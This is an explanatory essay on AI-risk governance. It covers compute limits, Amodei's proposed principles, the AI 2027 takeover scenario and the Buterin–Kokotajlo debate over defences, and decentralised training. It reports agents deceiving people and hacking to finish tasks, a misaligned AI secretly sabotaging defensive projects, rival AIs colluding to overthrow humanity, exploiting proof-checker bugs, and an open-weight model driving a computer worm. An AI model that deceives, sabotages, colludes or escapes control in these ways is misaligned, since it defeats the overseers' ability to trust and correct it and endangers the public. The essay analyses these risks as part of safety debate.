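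These cases are good evidence that agents already deceive people and attack computers when it helps with a task. They are weaker evidence for the last step, because the agents were trying to finish tasks or raise scores rather than following a long-term plan to take power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks greater ability alone could make the same behaviour catastrophic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he worries that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

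### Why this favours few developers

If one uncontrolled superintelligence can defeat everyone, safety depends on the least careful developer. The chance that at least one developer loses control is about 10% with five developers and 64% with fifty, if each has an independent 2% chance of doing so. Having several teams build the same component, as Buterin advised in 2016, reduces risk when one good version is enough to keep a system running. Here, more developers add risk because one bad version is enough to cause the disaster. The calculation would change if the careful developers' AI could contain the careless one's.

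Verdon trusts competition to keep any company from gaining too much power, but competition can also make each developer less careful. Even if two companies would both prefer to slow down and spend longer on safety, one that does so alone loses customers and investors to the other. Both therefore keep racing, a situation that game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

Christiano also thinks the leading companies' security is too weak to stop a determined government from stealing their models or the methods behind them. If a company then discovered that its AI was dangerous, it might be unable to stop, because a rival would be running a stolen copy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him on the companies' work on better algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now". He wants them to secure their models and research secrets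 before they resume. On this view, publishing methods openly gives the next careless developer a head start, though many blockchain developers regard it as a safeguard.

In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark describes an experiment that shows how a developer loses control over how a model is used by releasing its weights. Researchers built a prototype computer worm that runs an open-weight model on the machines it infects and uses the model to plan its next attack. About 37% of its full attacks succeeded. No company could cut the worm off, because it did not depend on any company's service.

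### The case for controlling chips

Compute governance means limiting or monitoring AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. Its appeal is mostly that chips are easier to control than software. Anyone can easily copy code and model weights, but inspectors can count chips and customs officers can stop them at a border. Training a leading model takes so many chips that their electricity use is hard to hide. Most advanced chips also depend on Nvidia and TSMC, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few firms. The need for these chips is also an obstacle for decentralised AI networks.

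A country could require companies to report large training runs, or ban runs above a certain size. Countries that agreed to a common limit could inspect one another's data centres and count the chips, which would give them some assurance that the others weren't cheating. They would have to rely much more on trust if there were no chips to count.

The main weakness of a fixed limit on computation is that algorithms improve. If developers halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, after three years the limit allows a model that would originally have needed eight times as much computation. This is already a practical problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, who thinks efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

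OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has instead proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity falls as a model's predictions improve, whether the improvement comes from more chips or better methods. But inspectors can't measure it from outside a data centre, so they would need access to the company's models. Decentralised training could also weaken chip limits by spreading a large run across many small sites.

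### From the July letter to Amodei's five principles

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

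Nolan (2026) reported on the letter the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 signatures by 2 August. Pachocki and Amodei both signed. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI endorsed the idea and said it hoped to work on the tools with other companies and "the open-source community".

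Amodei went further in September and called for a slowdown. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

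In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, he proposed five principles for US legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine each frontier model. The government could block its release, and even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
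3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A waiting period would keep a much stronger model from immediately helping to build its successors, so that AI could not improve itself without people involved.
5. Further rules would moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

Anthropic has started a voluntary version, including a 14-day wait before a new model may do research on improving later ones. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. Amodei does not expect voluntary steps to be enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger everyone.

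He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He would use export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to hold China back while American companies slow down. The controls make it easier to win support for a domestic slowdown, but they also give China a reason to see the plan as an attempt to keep it behind, which could make a joint agreement harder to reach.

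Some of Amodei's critics agree with him about the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the legislation but thinks Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate" and that the company's racing encourages others to race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Amodei's answer is to let governments and outside evaluators decide, but a slowdown that applied equally to everyone would still tend to preserve the leader's position.

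Others want to go beyond his plan. MIRI wants governments to halt development. Supporters of SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") want staff to quit and say why if they think the work is dangerous. Under the writer Scott Alexander's Plan C, a fallback if there is no global pause, safety-minded companies would gain a lead and then pause together to work on alignment.

All of these plans depend on researchers using the extra time well. Christiano expects better grading of AI answers to help with the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has more than a 50% chance of controlling a superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems will help find the solution, which requires people to trust those systems before the problem is solved.

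### The strands closest to the decentralisers

Some safety researchers also fear what people will do with AI they can control. In the Forethought paper on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, outside auditors to check the systems for secret loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to powerful capabilities so that no leader has them alone. They share the decentralisers' fear of concentrated power, but they recommend dividing power among a few institutions that can watch one another rather than giving everyone the most capable models.

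The two fears sometimes call for the same measure. An evaluator inside a company can check both for an AI deceiving its developers and for an executive secretly making it loyal to himself. The fears conflict over giving a government the power to block training, which protects the public from a reckless company but could help the government keep the best AI for itself. Amodei would require a well-defined administrative process to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. This would restrain a government that follows its own rules, but coup researchers mostly worry about governments that break them.

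Nielsen, whose notes on d/acc raised the problem of "recipes for ruin", thinks it is a mistake to focus on rogue AI. In *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) he argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence gives, including the power to make dangerous technologies more easily. People who find a rogue AI implausible therefore dismiss the whole risk too quickly. He also warns that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Human feedback, for example, made language models easier to control but also much more useful as products. On his argument, neither alignment nor decentralisation is enough, because a well-behaved AI in everyone's hands could still help someone build a weapon.

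Researchers who prioritise resilience are the closest to d/acc. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when dangerous people have these models. They see alignment as only one of many protections and resilience as the most neglected. The air filters and secure software that Buterin proposes would fit easily into their programme.

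Their disagreement with MIRI is partly about speed. They expect AI to transform society, but think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research alone. In a test that Clark describes, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected both attempts for lack of original contribution. Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. If Christiano is right about the next year, there may be too little time to build the resilience they want.

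Kapoor and colleagues also differ from much of the crypto community in wanting to reform existing institutions rather than replace them with software. They would count a hospital regulator that tests new drugs faster as progress, but it would not reduce anyone's dependence on a central authority.

The mainstream is also less uniform on open models than its critics suggest. Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 letter supporting open weights, and Amodei warned that people could misuse such models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. But the company also said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Willison.

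MIRI is further from the decentralisers on openness, but it shares their distrust of the leading companies. Amodei's plan would leave a small number of supervised companies building ever more powerful AI, which is close to the future Wang and Buterin fear. An international halt would stop those companies too. It would also require governments to monitor the world's largest data centres for as long as the halt lasted.

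## Could defences hold against a misaligned superintelligence?

Buterin and mainstream AI safety researchers have argued most directly over *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence may kill everyone. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027*, published on 10 July 2025, argues that people could make such an attack much harder. The two sides disagree about the offence–defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack something compared with protecting it. The next day, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had co-written the scenario, reposted the essay on LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it passage by passage. Other researchers also joined the discussion.

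### The scenario and Buterin's objection

Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as their best guess about the next five years. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds superhuman AI in 2027 while racing a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the better of the story's two endings, the Americans slow down at a critical moment so that people can still understand how their AI thinks. In the other, OpenBrain wrongly believes it has solved alignment, and an AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. The AI covers prairies and ice caps with factories until people get in its way. In mid-2030 it quietly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors.

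Buterin objected that the leading AI in AI 2027 gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. In the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029, and he argued that if technology moves that fast, defenders should get some of it too. An AI that can turn forests into factories by 2030 probably has a slightly weaker rival, which could install filters and sensors in people's buildings. Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but he did not argue about dates or about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous by default.

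Kokotajlo saw no contradiction. He imagines that in 2028 the leading companies merge with their competitors, partner with them or drive them out of business. The new technologies exist, but nearly all the AIs that develop them belong to OpenBrain or DeepCent and are misaligned.

### Biological weapons

Buterin's defence against engineered diseases relies on the clean air and rapid testing he had already proposed for ordinary pandemics. He estimated that better air could cut transmission by a factor of four, prompt testing and quarantine by three, and a simple boost to the immune defences in people's airways by 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, near the top of his range of 10 to 20.

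Buterin thought this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an eighteenfold cut would bring that number to one or a little below, but a tenfold cut would leave the outbreak growing.

Testing matters most against a weapon that spreads without symptoms. If people don't know they are infected, they don't quarantine, and the combined reduction falls from 18 to six. Standard PCR tests can't find an unknown virus because they search for known genetic sequences. Buterin would add sensors that continuously read the genetic material in the environment and raise an alarm when something new appears.

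He did not expect people to come through such an attack unharmed. His biological defences did not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules). But he thought neither could wipe people out suddenly, and that a good chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

Kokotajlo conceded part of this. His gut feeling was that a real conflict would be more like "a messy war" than the clean strike in the scenario. He and his co-authors had kept the strike simple to save words. He still expected humanity to lose once OpenBrain and the US government trusted a deceptive superintelligence.

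Deterrence also gives the AI a reason to weaken the defences before it attacks. Viliam, a LessWrong commenter, suggested that the AI could make disaster preparation seem embarrassing, design filters that let one particular virus through, and keep track of everyone who owns a better filter. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected more generally that a superintelligence would probably choose a method better than any that people can think of. Demski is right that nobody can list and block every method, but some defences, such as air filters, don't need such a list.

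### Hacking

An AI that could hack the filters and sensors could stop them from blocking or detecting a virus. Buterin accepted that his biological defences would work on a large scale only under three conditions: local authorities, rather than puppets of Consensus-1, ran physical security; Consensus-1 could not hack every country's defences at once; and it could not control information so completely that nobody wanted to defend themselves.

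Buterin expects defenders to have the advantage in the end, though many security professionals think true computer security is a lost cause. An AI that finds bugs is very dangerous while only attackers have it, but if everyone has it, developers can run it on each new version of a program and fix the bugs before release. He expects bugs to persist where people struggle to say what they want, or where security isn't important enough to pay for. He doesn't think either exception covers the computers that keep people alive.

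He also pointed to a long fall in the number of bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code, although he took the figures from a survey by OpenAI's Deep Research tool. The scenario has 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they can't write code without such flaws, he argued, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario depicts. But those copies are on the attacker's side, so they might be able to write secure code for people and choose not to.

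Kokotajlo thought good computer security might prevent a sudden defeat but not a slower one. Even if France had a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, it would still have to fight an army of robots and drones from American and Chinese factories. Lukas Finnveden of Forethought pointed out that Buterin's first condition was meant to prevent this, because no single AI would control even the American forces. The US government might buy military AI from several companies, for instance. Kokotajlo replied that the government would not take such precautions, because they would slow it down in the race with China and it would already believe OpenBrain's AI was aligned.

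### Persuasion

A superintelligence might not need to defeat people's defences if it could convince them that they didn't need any. Buterin proposes a more fragmented internet, where no single platform reaches everyone, and an AI that runs on each person's own device, acts in that person's interests and warns them of manipulation. The user would then have help from an analyst only slightly less intelligent than the superintelligence. He cited Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone.

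Buterin doubted that everyone would have such an assistant in time, but he thought it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the main decisions. Many of them already consult several AIs.

Kokotajlo objected that nobody in the race ending knows how to make an AI loyal to anyone. DeepCent's systems may be nearly as capable, but they are also misaligned because DeepCent has been racing too. American leaders would also be right not to trust a Chinese adviser. Consulting several AIs helps officials only if at least one is honest.

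Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, complained more broadly about people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead. Some chatbot users had developed delusions that the chatbot encouraged. He asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of this "AI-induced psychosis", and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that even after COVID-19, governments had not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous.

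His examples show that society often fails to prepare for a danger, not that defence never works. Email providers built good spam filters only after spam had become a nuisance, but the filters still made email usable. But a superintelligence might not allow a second attempt, as Yudkowsky had argued on Bankless.

### Would the AI sabotage the defences?

Most of these objections depend on who builds the defences. Demski argued that in the scenario all the best AIs belong to one coalition, so any technology that could stop a takeover would have to come from the AIs planning it. Those AIs could fail to invent the technology, or supply a version that doesn't work.

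Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, suggested that people might notice if the AI was holding back on defensive work. OpenBrain's staff could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts the same question. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the staff could train it to stop. He admitted that OpenBrain probably wouldn't make this much effort.

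Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to OpenAI. He argued that a company that cared greatly about preventing concentrated power would develop better ways to govern itself and lobby to make them compulsory, and that OpenAI does not do this. Few people see that as proof of bad intentions, because they disagree about what the company should be doing. Similarly, Consensus-1 could fund many impressive d/acc projects and neglect only those that would stop it. Finnveden replied that OpenBrain's employees would have much more power over their AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if the company's whole staff distrusted the AI, but he was imagining a company where the leaders trusted it and only a few junior employees were worried.

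Kokotajlo also challenged Buterin's preference for protecting targets over catching attackers, which Buterin describes as armouring the sheep instead of hunting down all the wolves. Buterin worries that a powerful AI could take over a worldwide surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo too prefers protecting targets when that is possible, but argues that society pursues murderers because it can't put everyone in body armour. He thinks superintelligence is similar, in that weaker AIs may safely be misaligned but people must make sure that the most powerful ones are not.

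### Would rival AIs help people or each other?

Having more AI developers raises the chance of disaster, but if an aligned AI can protect people from a misaligned one, it also raises the chance that someone builds an aligned AI. Buterin's argument requires several AIs of similar ability, at least one of which is aligned.

Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead would probably be too large for other companies to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, even while AI was rapidly improving itself. But he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to put a careful company more than three months behind.

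Davidson thought six months would be fine, because large-scale physical infrastructure takes years to build and the attacker has to build things too. He saw this as a reason for hope if just one company solves alignment, and as a reason not to merge all the companies into one project. His reply works well for an attack that needs factories or many robots, but less well for hacking or persuasion, which could be over before a slower rival had installed anything.

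Having many companies may also help less than expected. Demski pointed out that even hundreds or thousands of them would train their systems with similar methods and data. Suppose each of five companies has a 30% chance of aligning its AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83% if their outcomes are independent, but only 30% if they use the same methods and all succeed or fail together.

If every AI is misaligned, the danger is that they cooperate. Finnveden thought they could probably overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Another commenter, GideonF, suggested that one of three AIs might prefer a deal with people that gave it 80% of future resources to an equal split with the other two. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could neither check nor enforce such a deal, so the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them.

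Davidson was more optimistic about bargaining, arguing that a single AI that sided with people could expose all the others. People could also back their promises with courts and contracts, while AIs planning to break the law would have less reason to trust one another. Finnveden supported offering deals but did not think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He doubted that people would offer enough, or that they could tell which AI was telling the truth when several AIs, all much cleverer than people, accused each other.

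### Where Buterin and Kokotajlo agreed

Buterin drew two practical conclusions that Kokotajlo accepted. The first was that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if safety depends on other people keeping up with the leader. Kokotajlo wrote, "I agree with this actually." The second was that people should stop assuming the only way forward is to build one dominant AI, align it and ensure it wins the race. Kokotajlo wants countries to regulate advanced AI together instead. He said this arrangement would be a single dominant power only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one.

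He thinks attackers generally have the advantage with AI, and that international regulation could work anyway. But he agreed that defenders would have a better chance if superintelligence took longer to arrive.

Buterin also wants superintelligence to take longer to develop, and favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware as the least intrusive way to slow it down. He supports alignment research and rules that make AI companies more transparent. He does not think that releasing a model openly justifies pushing its abilities further.

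### Evidence from smart contracts

Smart contracts offer a small-scale test of AI attackers against AI defenders. Their code is usually public, and anyone who finds the right flaw can take the money they hold. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), contracts routinely secure more than $100 billion.

OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench in February 2026 to measure how well AI agents handle serious flaws that earlier security audits had found. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes its three tasks. In the first, an agent audits the code, and a second model counts how many of the known flaws the agent reported. In the second, the agent repairs the code so that known attacks fail and the program still passes its original tests. In the third, the agent attacks a contract on a private copy of Ethereum, and the grader checks whether the money has moved.

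Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* reports the best scores at the time of release, which were 72.2% for attack, 41.5% for repair and 45.6% for detection. Cantina, a security company, concluded that attack was ahead of defence. But the attack test covered 24 flaws, the repair test 45 and the detection test 120, so the scores aren't directly comparable. OpenZeppelin (2026), another security company, also found at least four flaws labelled "high severity" that nobody could exploit in practice.

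OpenAI and Paradigm concluded that the main difficulty was finding flaws. Attackers and defenders both have to do this, but an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender needs to find them all. Suppose a contract has three serious flaws and an agent has an independent 45.6% chance of finding each. An attacker using this agent would find at least one 84% of the time, while a defender would find all three only 9% of the time. Buterin answers that the defender can search first. If both sides use the same agent and it always finds the same flaws, the defender can fix everything the attacker would have found. The defender loses this advantage if the attacker has a better agent or can make many more attempts.

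Thefts in 2026 suggest that many defenders are not searching for bugs before attackers do. *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* (Chaliasos, 2026) cites the security company PeckShield, which counted 16 cryptocurrency hacks in January, about 40 in each month from April to June, and a record 50 in August. Losses in August were $136 million, about half of July's total, and averaged $2.7 million per hack. Chaliasos's explanation is that smaller targets become worth attacking if an attack that used to take a specialist weeks now takes days. The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. Chaliasos works for zkSecurity, which sells an AI auditing tool, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

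Some of the flaws were easy to find. The first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge systems came in 2026, and both were possible because developers had not properly finished the initial setup. Chaliasos says a very simple prompt finds this mistake immediately. Friendly hackers exploited the mistake to rescue about $1.5 million from one system, and an attacker drained 5 ether from the other.

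AI is helping defenders too. zkSecurity's tools found real bugs in cryptography libraries, including one from the internet company Cloudflare, but missed some that the firm discovered later. Chaliasos still thinks most attackers adapt faster than most defenders. His view supports Yudkowsky's complaint about timing, even if Buterin is right about where computer security will end up.

### Proofs of correctness

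Formal verification, which Buterin recommended in 2016, could give defenders a more lasting advantage because a proof covers every possible input, including those a bug search might miss. Such proofs used to take experts so long that few programmers bothered. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this and bring the technique into mainstream software engineering.

An example came within a few months. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reported that a general-purpose AI, not specially trained to prove theorems, had translated the compression library zlib into Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. The translation passed zlib's tests, and the AI then proved it correct. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, a developer describes approving AI-written proofs on a phone, with 200 to 600 changes to the code a day.

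In May, Buterin (2026) argued for this approach in *Vitalik*. It works best when the goal is much simpler than the program. STARKs, a type of cryptographic proof that somebody ran a program correctly, require very complicated software, but their main security claim fits in one sentence. If a STARK indicates that a program turns a certain input into a certain output, then either it does or somebody has broken the underlying cryptography. People can read that security claim and let a computer check the proof, without reading the code or trusting whoever wrote it.

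This partly answers the worry about sabotage. A misaligned AI could write both the code and the proof, and an ordinary proof checker should still reject a wrong proof. People could therefore use some defensive software from an AI they don't trust. Ruthenis had anticipated this in the discussion of deals, and expected a superintelligence to exploit bugs in the proof checker or choose a claim that people would misunderstand. The part of Lean that has to be trusted is small, and other programs can check its proofs independently. This helps with bugs in the checker, but doesn't stop people from misunderstanding the claim being proved.

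Verified software has failed even when no enemy designed it. Buterin describes a verified C compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, which produced a number too large for the space available. Its developers had assumed that another program would catch such errors. A verified cryptography library produced different keys on different machines because part of its code was not fully proved. Hardware can also leak secrets through electrical signals that the proof doesn't cover. Chaliasos expects that checking whether people have proved the right thing will become a profession.

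Buterin therefore sees proofs as an addition to the many improvements, such as safer programming languages and better testing, that have been reducing bugs for decades. He cites Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which believes defenders can eventually find all the bugs because their number is finite. He considers AI's ability to find bugs a severe but temporary problem.

In September Buterin repeated this view in a dispute about Bitcoin. Crowdfund Insider (2026) reports that Liron Shapira, an investor who comments on AI risk, gave a 50% chance that Bitcoin's price would fall by at least half within two years because AI had undermined confidence in its security. Buterin took the other side and said about 90% of his wealth already depended on being right. He again thought the main difficulty was getting through the transition. His stake shows he is sincere, but a stable Bitcoin price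 would be weak evidence about superintelligence.

### What would settle the dispute

The main disagreement is over how many AIs of similar ability will exist, and whether any of them will be aligned. If one misaligned AI were far ahead of the rest, people would have only the defences they had already built and those they could check for themselves. If an aligned AI were close behind it, Buterin's proposals would be much more promising. If several AIs had similar abilities and all were misaligned, people would have to hope that the AIs failed to cooperate with each other.

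Researchers can measure some of this before a superintelligence exists. They can track how many months ahead the leading company is and compare that lead with the time it takes to fit air filters or replace insecure software. They can also test whether models from different companies misbehave in the same situations. If so, having a second company offers less protection than it seems to.

Researchers could also test sabotage by telling a strong model to hide a flaw in a defensive project, then seeing whether people working with a weaker model they trust can find it. Finding the flaw often would support Davidson, while failing to find it would support Kokotajlo, at least for that kind of project. As with other safety tests, the results would become less reliable as models grew more capable.

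Kokotajlo proposed an easier test. He asked Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, with a page on the defences people could start building now and up to three on how they stop AIs that have already won their leaders' trust. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on the assistants that are supposed to resist persuasion. Nobody in the story could build them until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried. A convincing story would have to include who builds each defence and when, though it would not prove that the defences would work. Air filters and verified software have an advantage because people can start installing them before a superintelligence exists to interfere.

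## Does spreading training and model weights make AI safer?

Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* works only if other AIs stay close behind the most capable one. People in crypto hope to keep them close through decentralised training and by releasing models with open weights. Decentralised training uses machines in many places, often owned by different people, to train one model over ordinary internet connections. The two approaches don't have to go together, and the best open-weight models come from companies with their own data centres. Open weights have already changed who can use powerful AI, while decentralised training is still thousands of times smaller than frontier training.

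### How decentralised training works

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. At each step, chips process some text, work out how to change every parameter so the model predicts that text slightly better, and combine their results. Chips in a data centre do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*.

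The internet is too slow to send a full set of changes to a large model after every training step. If a model has 10 billion parameters and each takes up 2 bytes, a full set of changes is 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second. If the chips needed 20 seconds to compute each step, they would spend almost 90% of their time waiting.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the chips can share their results much less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a method that works in rounds:

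1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps on its own share of the text.
3. Each site compares its new parameters with the ones it started from, and sends the difference to the others.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second optimiser (a rule for turning measurements into parameter changes) applies the average to the shared model, and the next round begins.

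Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average change is −0.08, so the simplest update would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo's second optimiser also takes earlier rounds into account, and lowers the parameter further if those rounds lowered it too.

If the sites share every 500 steps, the 160 seconds of sending averages 0.32 seconds per step. Douillard and colleagues found that eight groups of chips using DiLoCo did as well as chips that shared at every step, while communicating 500 times less. Training also continued when some machines dropped out.

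Adding more sites makes the method less efficient. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. It bases this on results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). It also estimates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to get the same result, though this extrapolates far beyond eight sites.

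Developers have since found ways to send less in each round. Covenant AI, which trains models on the Bittensor network, has each site send only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each change it sends takes 12 bits for its position and 2 bits for its rough size, so the site sends 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times less. The site saves what it left out and adds most of it to the next round, so small changes that keep recurring are eventually sent.

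Pluralis Research splits the model across machines. Each machine holds one stage and passes its results to the machine with the next stage, so people can take part with graphics cards too small to hold the whole model. In *Agora* (2026), Pluralis reports training a model with 8.6 billion parameters this way in 40 days. The 330 machines that contributed mostly used consumer graphics cards, and no participant ever held all the weights.

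The later stages of training are easier to spread out. To teach a model to reason, developers have it attempt many problems and reward the attempts that succeed. Machines can produce these attempts separately, even with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing model with 32 billion parameters.

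### How large the runs have become

A standard estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training text. The table applies this estimate to three of the largest training runs over the internet and to Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in data centres. The scores come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which tested all four models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%.

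| Model | Developer | Parameters | Word fragments | Computation (operations) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

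Covenant-72B is the first of the internet-trained models in the table to match an ordinary model of its size. The two developers trained on different text, so the comparison can't show exactly how much the method weakened the model, but it clearly didn't ruin it. Consilience, which Nous was still training, did no better than guessing, despite using nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1.

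However, Llama 2 came out in July 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. Covenant-72B, after further training as a chatbot, solved 26.3% of the problems on MATH, a test of competition mathematics. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) describes progress at the frontier as going from chatbots in 2024 to "proving the Riemann Hypothesis" in 2026.

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in frontier training had been growing about fivefold a year. If that continued, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use several thousand times as much computation as the decentralised Covenant-72B run.

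Covenant-72B also had fewer participants than the word "decentralised" suggests. An average of 16.9 contributors took part in each round, and each needed a machine with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 contributor IDs over the run. They treat this as a minimum because an ID can change hands, but one person can also hold several IDs, so the number of people could be lower. Pluralis used more machines, and much cheaper ones, but about a twentieth of the computation.

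Prime Intellect was founded to decentralise AI training, but it trained its next large model, INTELLECT-3, on a centralised system because it found a single site more practical for that run.

### How a token network pays for AI work

Covenant AI let anyone contribute without approval, and Bittensor paid contributors in its token, TAO. A network that pays strangers has to detect people who send useless work or copy someone else's. Covenant AI used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which members of its team had tried on a 1.2-billion-parameter model in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025).

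A validator, a participant who judges other people's work, measures how well the model predicts a small sample of text before and after adding a contributor's changes. Changes that improve the predictions more get a higher score. The validator also checks whether the changes help more with text assigned to that contributor than with other text. Honest work should help most with the assigned text. If the changes help more with the other text, they get a negative score, because the contributor may have copied them.

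Gauntlet measures whether a contribution makes the model better at predicting text, so it would not necessarily catch somebody who added a harmful behaviour that appears only in rare situations. A company can at least vet the staff who work on its model, but Covenant AI wanted to do without vetting.

Bittensor contains many subnets, each of which pays for one kind of AI work. When several validators score the same contributor, the network weights their scores by stake, which is the TAO that they or their backers have locked up. Suppose a validator with 60% of the stake gives a contributor 0.2 out of 1, and two others with 40% between them each give 0.8. A simple average would be 0.6, and an average weighted by stake would be 0.44. But Bittensor also cuts each score down to the highest level that holders of most of the stake support, so the contributor ends up with 0.2. This rule stops validators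 with a minority of the stake from inflating their friends' pay, but it also lets a validator with a majority decide how much every contributor is paid.

Rewards on Bittensor appear to depend more on wealth than on quality. In *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), Lui and Sun studied all 64 subnets then active and found that stake explained rewards much better than performance did. They proposed tying rewards more closely to performance and capping the largest stakes in a subnet, so that more people would have to collude to control it. The Ethereum Foundation partly funded the work, so some of this criticism has come from within crypto.

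*AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) looked at ten projects and found that nearly all do their AI work on ordinary computers outside the blockchain, and use the blockchain mostly for payments, records and votes. This is sensible, because it would be enormously expensive for every computer on a blockchain to repeat the same AI calculation. A project that works this way can still be decentralised, since many different people could own the computers that do the AI work.

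Mafrur's more serious criticism is that many projects copy the structure of a centralised AI service and add a token for payments and votes. SingularityNET, for example, lets token holders vote, but a foundation leads its strategy. Token prices are a poor guide to whether anyone needs the tokens. Studies that Mafrur cites found that AI tokens made unusual gains, peaking at more than 41%, within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, although ChatGPT ran on none of these networks.

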